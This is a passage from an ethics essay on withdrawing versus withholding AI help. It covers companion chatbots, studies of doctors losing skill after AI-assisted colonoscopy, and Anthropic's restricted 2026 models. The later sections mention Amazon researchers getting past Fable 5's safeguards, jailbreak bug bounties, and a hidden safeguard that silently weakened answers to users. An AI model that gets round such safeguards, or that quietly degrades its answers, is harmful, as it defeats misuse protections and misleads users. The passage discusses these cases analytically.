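If we judge by reliance, he has as strong a claim as any user. But if reliance alone entitled people to keep a feature, a developer's most addictive features would be the hardest to remove, and the developer could protect a harmful product by getting more people hooked on it. Any duty that arises from dependence must therefore be to the person, not to keep supplying what they depend on.

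Lange's account can handle this case. The duty of care requires a developer to look for patterns of harm and to act when it finds them. Loyalty can require more. If a developer's interest in engagement shapes how the assistant behaves, and the developer can remove neither the interest nor its effect, Lange thinks it must stop the activity altogether. So the relationship that gives users a right to fair warning may also require the developer to withdraw a feature.

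A change is harder to judge when there is no clear pattern of harm and the developer merely believes that people are better off with a companion that flatters them less. Lange thinks that imposing such a change on existing users exceeds the developer's authority even if the belief is correct. He wants a stronger justification for these changes and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose. On this view, a developer that thinks GPT-4o is bad for people, but can't point to anyone it has hurt, would have good reason to offer a less agreeable model and let users keep the old one.

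Much then depends on who decides whether a user's judgement is impaired. The man with the neighbours will insist that his is fine, and a developer with a costly model to retire has a motive to find that its users are unwell. Lange suggests independent review, so that the developer does not make the final decision. His line between safety and paternalism also depends partly on the law. He counts a change as a matter of safety if a law requires the developer to protect vulnerable users, and as paternalism if the developer acts on its own view of what is good for them. The same change could therefore need a stronger justification in a country that had not yet passed laws on AI companions.

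How a developer should treat existing users depends on what harm the feature does. Letting them keep it, as Luka did, suits a feature that is harmless to adults who want it. It would be the worst policy for a feature that feeds delusions, because existing users are the ones it has already had time to affect. Like the maker of Frankenstein's creature in Hershenov's example, the developer would owe them help only until they could manage without the feature. In the lonely man's case, that would mean changing the companion soon, telling him why, and putting him in touch with someone who can help.

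## Doctors after their AI is taken away

A clinic that loses its dosing assistant may be worse at checking doses than before it had one, because its nurses are out of practice. The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. These doctors, called endoscopists, look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some now use software that marks suspicious growths on the screen.

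### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still worked without it on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

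Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Doctors who find adenomas at a higher rate prevent more cancers, but the researchers did not follow these patients to see who became ill. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before the software arrived and eight after.

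Another change that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The rate also fell furthest at the centres where it had been highest, perhaps because those centres had just had an unusually good few months.

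In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors had partly redirected their skill. When software reliably spots growths, a doctor may put less effort into looking for them and more into checking that the camera has covered the whole bowel. This shift would not help a patient examined on a day without the software. The Polish researchers, replying to this and other letters, described their work as generating a hypothesis and asked for trials to test it.

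### Conflicting evidence

The closest thing to such a trial comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed completely. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

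Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before they had AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was taken away. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. But some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

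Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill might fade once the software is permanently removed. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians lost little when they stopped using AI because it had not improved their detection.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year Japanese study of 4,712 colonoscopies, also found no decline in adenoma detection during examinations without AI. The centre had installed the software in half its rooms. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even in the rooms without it, while weaker ones stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that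 developers of the software were among its authors.

Unlike the Polish study, experiments outside medicine can include a group of people who never had the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a chatbot for a series of fraction problems, removed it without warning and set everyone three more. In the first experiment, participants who lost the chatbot solved 57 percent of the final problems, while those who never had it solved 74 percent. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, which probably removed more weak participants from the group without AI. When they instead screened everyone with an unaided test beforehand, the gap was smaller, at 71 percent versus 77 percent.

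These participants used AI for only a few minutes, and no money depended on their answers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that using an AI assistant harmed people's performance immediately after they lost it, and less educated participants did slightly better. But its follow-up asked about the task they had just finished, so it tested what they had taken in rather than whether they could do a new task alone.

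There is little evidence that doctors lose skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly showed this loss, the Polish one.

### Two comparisons

Even so, the Polish figures help clarify what it would mean for withdrawal to leave people worse off. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before they had AI. During the months when the software was sometimes on, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the patients they examined with it (186 of 734) and 22.4 percent of those they examined without it.

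Doctors who had lost the software for the day found adenomas in 29 fewer patients per thousand than doctors who still had it. This suggests that the software helped, but it doesn't show that taking it away is worse than never providing it, because patients at a hospital that never bought the software would also go without whatever it adds.

The second comparison is with patients whose doctors had never used the software. The study's closest equivalent is the same doctors a few months earlier, when they found adenomas in 60 more patients per thousand. A hospital that never bought the software would not have caused that loss. If the doctors had returned to 284 per thousand whenever the software was off, their patients would have been no worse off than if nobody had bought it, however many growths it found while it was on. So only the second comparison can show that withdrawing help leaves people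 worse off than withholding it. The American rule on voluntary undertakings uses the same comparison.

In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about 32 fewer patients per thousand after they lost the software than while they had it, but they did no worse than before they first used it. Their patients lost a benefit, but nothing suggests that those patients would have been better off if the hospitals had never tried the software.

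The Polish figures also suggest that introducing the software did some of the harm. Even with it on, the doctors found adenomas in 31 fewer patients per thousand than before it arrived, about half the drop seen with it off. Chance could explain this gap, and also the one between days with and without AI. But if both are real, introducing the software left patients worse off, and switching it off made things worse still.

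Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this gain arose because the doctors working without AI in those trials had grown used to having it and did worse without it.

### When stopping creates a new danger

Losing a treatment can also harm a patient in a way unrelated to the original illness. In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Persson and Savulescu describe a dying man whose machine gives him regular doses of a drug that might prolong his life. His body adapts to the drug so thoroughly that stopping it would kill him through a kind of shock. His doctors then discover that the drug isn't working, and that in a few minutes he will fall into a coma and die without waking. If they switch off the machine now, he will die of shock just when he would otherwise have lost consciousness.

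Persson and Savulescu call this case *Shock*. Switching off the machine creates a new cause of death, so these doctors kill the patient, whereas doctors who turn off an ordinary ventilator let the disease kill him. Persson and Savulescu don't think this makes switching off the machine wrong. The man loses no conscious life, so the doctors may choose either course, and if dying of shock were even slightly better for him, they should switch it off. They conclude that killing can't always be harder to justify than letting die.

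Lost skill resembles the adaptation in *Shock*, since it develops while the help continues and does its damage when the help stops. But an adenoma is an existing threat that grows in the patient's bowel whatever software the hospital has, and a doctor who misses it leaves the patient less protected. If the patient later dies, the cancer kills him, much as the disease kills a patient after a doctor turns off his ventilator.

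The dosing clinic can come closer to *Shock*. Suppose a nurse who used to read the printed table correctly misreads it after two years of relying on the assistant, and gives a child too much gentamicin. She would not have made this mistake if the clinic had never had the assistant, so the clinic's adaptation to it created a new danger. The overdose still differs from the shock because it depends on what the nurse does, and the clinic could have prevented it by keeping her in practice.

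For patients, whether the danger is new probably matters less than whether they would have faced it without the help. Kamm judges letting die less harshly partly because the victim loses only what the helper was providing. She grants that the killing in *Shock* has almost the same moral weight as letting the man die by ending his treatment, presumably because he too loses only time that the machine might have given him. A patient whose doctor has lost skill may lose more than the AI's help, because his chance of detection may be lower than if nobody had ever offered the doctor AI. So if the Polish figures are right, Kamm's reason for leniency towards people who withdraw their own aid does not fully apply.

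### The poisoned teapot

If a developer's product made people worse at their jobs, the developer is partly responsible for their needing help. In a related case from the philosopher Jason Hanna, you put poison in the morning in a teapot that somebody drinks from every afternoon. Unless you warn him now, he will drink it and die. Keeping quiet would let your earlier act become a killing, though it would not itself be killing him. Philosophers call this letting yourself do harm.

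According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna's variations suggest that letting yourself do harm falls somewhere between doing harm and merely allowing it. If you can either warn the tea drinker or save five strangers from drowning, it seems you must warn the tea drinker, although you would normally save the five. But if you can reach the teapot only by driving over an unconscious person in the road, it seems you may not drive over them, even if five people are about to drink.

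Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, argues that governments and companies can also let their own earlier acts do harm, because they last long enough to be answerable for what they did years before. She imagines a city council that bought cheap, faulty railway switches and now declines to replace them. Similarly, a developer would be letting its earlier act do harm if it learned that its assistant had eroded nurses' skills and then switched it off without helping them recover.

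Hanna's first variation implies that the developer should put nurses whose skill has faded through using its assistant ahead of others with the same need. If it can afford to train either a hundred of these nurses or five hundred who never learned to read the table properly, it should probably start with the hundred. Under the second variation, if the assistant has started recommending ten times the right dose, the developer may not keep it running merely because the nurses are out of practice, since that would endanger more children.

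Unlike the poisoner, the developer meant to help, and its product did help for two years. Unruh doesn't think good intentions remove the duty to warn. You would still have to warn the tea drinker even if you had put the poison in the teapot because that was the only safe place to hide it from a murderer. But she suggests that the duty may come from having wronged people by putting them at risk, and that is harder to show if the launch was reasonable and nobody knew that skills might fade. A company launching a similar product now can learn of that risk from the Polish study.

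The nurses may also have lost no skill, in which case the developer has done nothing comparable to poisoning. Unruh considers someone who doesn't know whether the white powder she put in the tea was arsenic or sugar. Unruh thinks this person may hurry back to pour the tea away, even if five other people die as a result, if she is 75 percent sure that it was arsenic. The evidence on lost skill doesn't justify nearly that much confidence. But the developer can check before it switches the assistant off, for instance by paying for a week in which the nurses work out doses themselves and a pharmacist corrects them.

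The hundred nurses and their patients have a complaint that the five hundred lack, because they would have been better off if the developer had left them alone. Persson finds it somewhat self-indulgent to care more about harm one has caused than about equal harm from elsewhere. He would have a point if the developer only wanted a clear conscience, but this complaint gives it another reason to care.

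### Restoring lost skill

Notice gives a clinic time to hire a pharmacist or to practise, but a clinic that doesn't know its nurses have lost skill may do neither. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, shows how a clinic could miss the loss. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, while those who had never asked solved 3.86. The first group's scores with AI had made them look better than they were without it. Weaker players may simply have asked for help more often, but either way, a clinic that judges its nurses by their record with the assistant will overrate them. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. A developer could include the unaided figure in its notice.

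They also recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this would help, because its doctors already worked without the software on some days and found fewer adenomas on those days. Practice sessions might still help if someone told the doctors what they had missed, which doesn't happen on ordinary days without AI.

Tapering raises a similar problem. A developer might run its assistant four days a week, then two, then none, much as doctors taper alprazolam. The nurses would then have a routine similar to the Polish doctors', and people who expect the software back may never fully return to doing the work themselves.

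It may be better to keep the assistant on every day and have it do less. The nurse could work out each dose first, and the assistant could alert her only if she was wrong, so that children stayed protected while she practised. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they had mainly used the chatbot for hints solved 76 percent of the final problems without it, about the same as people who had never had it. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the hints may not explain the difference, but the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

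None of this is possible if the assistant is too dangerous to run for another day. The developer would then have to pay a pharmacist to advise the nurses by telephone while they relearned the table. Its duty to repair lost skill would end when the clinics' error rate returned to its level before the assistant, because the developer could have withheld any further improvement from the start.

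## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5: abilities held back before release

Nurses can't lose skill by relying on an assistant that hasn't been released. If reliance is the main reason withdrawing help is worse than withholding it, a developer that restricts a system before launch should be less to blame than one that restricts it afterward. In 2026, Anthropic restricted several of its strongest Claude models before launch, though it also cut off some people who were already using them.

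### From April to November 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to crash or take over a computer. The model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Defenders can fix such flaws once they know about them, but a criminal with the same model could use them to attack hospitals or power grids.

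Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. The first group was eleven partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June the company added about 150 organisations in 15 countries. By then the model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to the security news site CyberScoop. When it expanded the programme, Anthropic said that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

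By 9 June Anthropic thought its safeguards were strong enough, and it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same underlying model, with fewer restrictions, went to the selected defenders as Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would catch harmless requests, and said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model safely and soon.

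In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies need to slow down, though he thinks stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable. He also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. In a separate decision, the company delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It wanted more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well it behaves as its developers intend). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*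 (2026) treats the two decisions as one.

Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring. It was therefore holding back abilities that did not exist yet, abilities that existed but had not reached all its staff, and abilities that were ready for customers who had never had them.

### How developers restrict an ability

Developers can restrict an ability at almost any stage. They can filter the training data, for instance by leaving out virology papers. They can train the model to refuse certain requests. They can try to remove knowledge by training the model further until it fails at one subject but does as well as before on the rest. Or they can leave the model unchanged and add a classifier that blocks certain requests, a system that reroutes them to a weaker model, or an access tier that reserves the full model for approved users.

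| Method | Did the ability ever exist? | Who has had it? | How could the developer restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | No, unless the model works it out from other material | Nobody | Train the model on the missing material |
| Training to refuse | Yes, and it remains in the model | The developer's staff, and users if refusals began after launch | Train the model further or return to an earlier version |
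| Removing knowledge after training | Yes, in an earlier version | The developer's staff, and users of any released earlier version | Return to a saved copy or teach the subject again |
| Blocking classifier | Yes, and it remains in the model | The developer's staff, and users from before the classifier | Loosen the classifier or switch it off |
| Rerouting | Yes, in the stronger model | The developer's staff, and users from before the rerouting | Send the requests to the stronger model |
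| Access tiers | Yes, in full | Approved users | Approve more users |

Filtering works best for an ability that depends on particular facts. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, so a developer probably could not filter out the hacking ability without damaging that general skill. The same can be true in biology. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. The model beat systems built specifically to work with proteins, though Anthropic had not trained it for the task.

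Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. In the alprazolam example, Claude Opus gave the psychiatrist the schedule that it had refused to give the patient. When a developer tries to remove knowledge instead, it can be hard to tell whether the model has lost it or merely stopped showing it.

Anthropic has published the most detail about Fable 5's classifiers. In tests where no one tried to evade them, the classifiers stopped the model from making progress on a set of hacking tasks. An outside bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

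The classifiers redirected requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but the rate varied widely by field. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a virologist might have met the fallback several times a day and a historian never. In August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). People asking what their lab results or symptoms meant were among those who benefited. Anthropic tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on routine security work.

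Users lose less from rerouting than from a refusal, because they still get an answer from the weaker model. The difference between the two models' answers may be nothing for a question about a common symptom, but it may be all the help that mattered to a security team looking for a flaw that only the stronger model can find.

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to models with fewer restrictions. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic also described security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a particular result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer cannot ask the model for an attack.

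Loosening a classifier takes little work compared with retraining a model. A developer that already runs the model and only has to change a setting can't claim that helping would be a heavy burden, so it has to justify withholding the ability almost entirely by the danger.

### An ability is not yet aid

Mythos Preview may have been able to find the OpenBSD flaw on the day Anthropic finished training it, but it helped nobody until someone ran it on the code and reported the result to OpenBSD's maintainers. A system can have an ability without anyone receiving aid from it, so if a developer disables an ability before anyone has used it, there is no aid to withdraw.

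McMahan's test gives the same result, since the developer would be removing protection that it had itself provided and that was not yet operative. An unreleased ability is even further from protecting anyone than the firefighter's net, which was already underneath the jumper.

Disabling the ability is therefore a case of withholding, but that doesn't make it acceptable. A firefighter who leaves the net in the engine while someone stands at the window of a burning building is also withholding aid, and needs a very good justification. Anthropic's justification was that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and would find them just as well for a criminal. A company that held back a model's ability to read doctors' handwriting so that it could charge more for it next year would also be withholding, but with a much weaker justification.

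The argument also assumes that an ability helps people only once they can use it. A hospital that runs OpenBSD on its firewall may never have heard of Mythos Preview, but the patch makes it safer, so the model was already helping people outside the programme. If Anthropic had shut the model down in May, the hospital would have kept the patch, which works without the model. Users of software that the model had not yet examined would have missed out on help they had never received.

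Suppose instead that the model had found a flaw in the hospital's firewall and its developer had shut the model down before anyone told the hospital. The developer would still know about the flaw and could warn the hospital by email without running the model again, so the model's dangers would not justify keeping quiet.

### The partners who lost Mythos 5

The argument fails for people who already have the ability, however few they are. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for all customers that day. It apologised to them and said its other models would not be affected.

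The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic thought the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating it for other partners, including foreign ones.

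This was a withdrawal, and it could have been serious for the defenders. A bank that had already patched its flaws with the model's help kept that protection, but a bank still searching might have been left with a list of flaws and no help fixing them. It could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. If attackers had exploited one of the remaining flaws that month, Anthropic would only have allowed the harm under McMahan's test, because it was supplying the model from its own resources.

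The government had not supplied the model, so it could not defend its order by claiming ownership. The order is closer to what Hanser calls preventing people from being saved, although the government had legal authority and a security reason. The order did not apply to American customers, but they also lost access because Anthropic could not reliably check nationalities in time and could cut off foreigners only by cutting off everyone.

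Early access can be worth giving even though outsiders may later lose it. By the time of the June expansion, the model had already found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, many of which might otherwise have stayed undetected until an attacker found them. The partners also knew that they were getting a preview. Telling them that access might end, and helping them fix what the model had already found if it did, would do more for them than never giving them access.

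### Promised abilities

People who never had an ability can still be harmed by not getting it if they acted on a promise that they would. In April Anthropic described safe, large-scale use of models as capable as Mythos Preview as its "eventual goal", which commits the company to very little. A business that cancelled a security contract because of that statement would be solely responsible for any resulting loss.

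Anthropic was more definite in its launch post for Fable 5, where it said that some biomedical researchers would be able "in the coming weeks" to join a programme that gave them the model without its biology and chemistry restrictions. Suppose a gene therapy laboratory heard that it had a place, turned down a specialised tool for predicting how viral shells assemble, and then learned that Anthropic had cancelled the programme. Anthropic would not have withdrawn anything the laboratory was using, but the laboratory would be worse off than if Anthropic had never mentioned the programme, which is the baseline that matters in *Florence v. Goldberg*.

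Subscribers had a smaller complaint of the same kind. Anthropic had told them that their plans would include Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, two weeks after launch, but the suspension came on the fourth day. When the model returned, Anthropic included it for one more week, for up to half of each subscriber's weekly usage limit. Someone who had subscribed on 10 June to try it got less than the company had advertised. A refund would probably make up for that, but not for the laboratory's loss if its rival tool is no longer on offer.

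The release pause in November delayed some launches. Anthropic was withholding help from customers who had only hoped for a better model. If it had given any of them a firm date, it would also owe them an early warning that the date had changed.

### Changing the safeguards after launch

Fable 5 came back in July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, it blocked the method in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. A programmer who had used Fable 5 for that work in June might now get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, so the tighter safeguard withdrew aid that programmer already had.

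The withdrawal removed something people had been using for about three days, and few of them could have reorganised their work around it in that time. This resembles writing a cheque and tearing it up straight away. A classifier introduced after two years of use would call for a longer notice period, unless attackers were already exploiting the gap, because notice to honest users would also alert the attackers.

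Anthropic began with broad restrictions on biology and relaxed them two months later. Starting strict lets a developer learn how people use the model while the public is still well protected, without taking away help that users already had. Suppose one developer blocks 10 percent of biology questions for six months and 2 percent for the next six, while another blocks 2 percent and then 10. If both receive the same number of questions each month, they block the same number over the year, but only the second takes help away from its users.

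The equivalence thesis gives no reason to prefer the first developer unless people have come to rely on the answers. Starting with strict limits also has a practical drawback. Users of Replika and GPT-4o got something back because they knew what they had lost and protested. A researcher who has never had a good answer about virology from Fable 5 may not know that one is possible, so the developer hears fewer complaints and has less reason to relax the restriction. Publishing a date for reviewing the restriction would help, because the developer would have to reconsider it even without protests.

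### Reductions that users can't see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard for requests about developing frontier AI models, including work on training infrastructure and AI chip design. According to Fortune (2026), the model still answered these requests, but the safeguard made its answers less effective without telling the user.

Anthropic described the safeguard in the model's system card, the document that sets out a model's tests and limits. The safeguard could alter the user's prompt or adjust the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that relying on those terms alone would favour the companies most willing to break them.

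Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* discussed the small group of people who study and spread AI outside the large companies. Anthropic soon reversed its decision, told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and said it would make the safeguards visible.

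The safeguard was there from the first day, so nobody who used Fable 5 had ever had its full help with these requests. By definition, Anthropic was withholding aid rather than withdrawing it. Yet this withholding seems worse than the suspension on 12 June, which removed both models entirely but was announced to everyone, so a customer who lost Fable 5 could turn to a rival the same evening.

Suppose a graduate student asks Fable 5 why her method for training small models keeps failing. The safeguard misclassifies her question as work on a frontier model and weakens the answer. She assumes this is the best answer a leading model can give, concludes that the method doesn't work and abandons it. If the model had openly refused, she would have asked a colleague or tried another company's model. The hidden reduction leaves her worse off than if she had never had Fable 5, much as an assistant that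 marks a dangerous dose as safe is worse than no assistant.

The damage could also spread beyond the 0.03 percent, because people in the field who know that some answers are deliberately weak have to wonder whether any poor answer is one of them. Even the announced safeguards caused some of this uncertainty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that professional testers could not readily tell whether they were using Fable 5 or a weaker model.

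There is a case for secrecy, since a rival company that can see it has been blocked will know to look for another way to get what it wants. That may justify hiding how a safeguard decides which answers to weaken. It is much harder to justify hiding from a user that her answer was weakened, because the safeguard will sometimes misclassify honest work as a competitor's. Visible safeguards may catch fewer rivals, but they let users who are caught by mistake know to seek help elsewhere.

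### Does delay harm anyone?

Some people in AI policy debates think that holding back progress harms no one. If a scientist retires a year before she would have discovered a cure, nobody blames her for the patients who die that year, because their disease killed them. By contrast, a factory that leaks a carcinogen into the water makes people ill, and they can sue. On this view, a company that delays a model is like the scientist, and calling its delay harmful holds it to a standard meant for the factory.

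On the opposing view, patients who die lose just as much whether we say that someone harmed them or that they missed a benefit. Amodei, who trained as a biologist and hoped to find treatments for diseases in his own family, gives AI's benefits as one of his reasons for not stopping its development. Those benefits have started to appear. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold and got strong candidates for nine of the fourteen proteins they targeted.

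Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A company that delays its own model is not doing harm in Woollard's sense, since patients have no claim to a model that it has not released, or to a cure that nobody has found. But allowing harm can still be wrong, depending partly on how many people would have been helped. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new model would lead to a drug that saves 100 lives a week, and that releasing the model six weeks late delays the drug by six weeks. About 600 people would die who would otherwise have lived. A company would be making a serious mistake if it left them out of its reasoning because it had "only" withheld help.

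The delay could also save lives. If fixing a safeguard during the six weeks gives a 1 percent chance of preventing an attack that would kill 100,000 people, the delay saves 1,000 lives on average. The doctrine of doing and allowing adds some support for the delay, because the 600 would die of a disease the company did not cause, while victims of the attack would die partly because the company had supplied the means. Nobody has good estimates of either number for a real model. Another company's model might also help some of the 600, and attackers might use one too.

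It also matters whether someone uses force to block aid. A surgeon who turns down a new patient is declining to help, but a man who keeps her out of the operating theatre at gunpoint is preventing help. Anthropic's pause resembles the surgeon's decision. The June order was closer to the second case, because the government stopped a company that was willing to help and customers who wanted its help. Amodei would like Congress to let a federal body decide when a pause in training is warranted, according to CyberScoop. Such a law could save many lives, and a government may have an authority that the gunman lacks. But the government could not defend a pause it imposed as merely declining to use its own resources, so it would have to show that the danger justified the loss of help.
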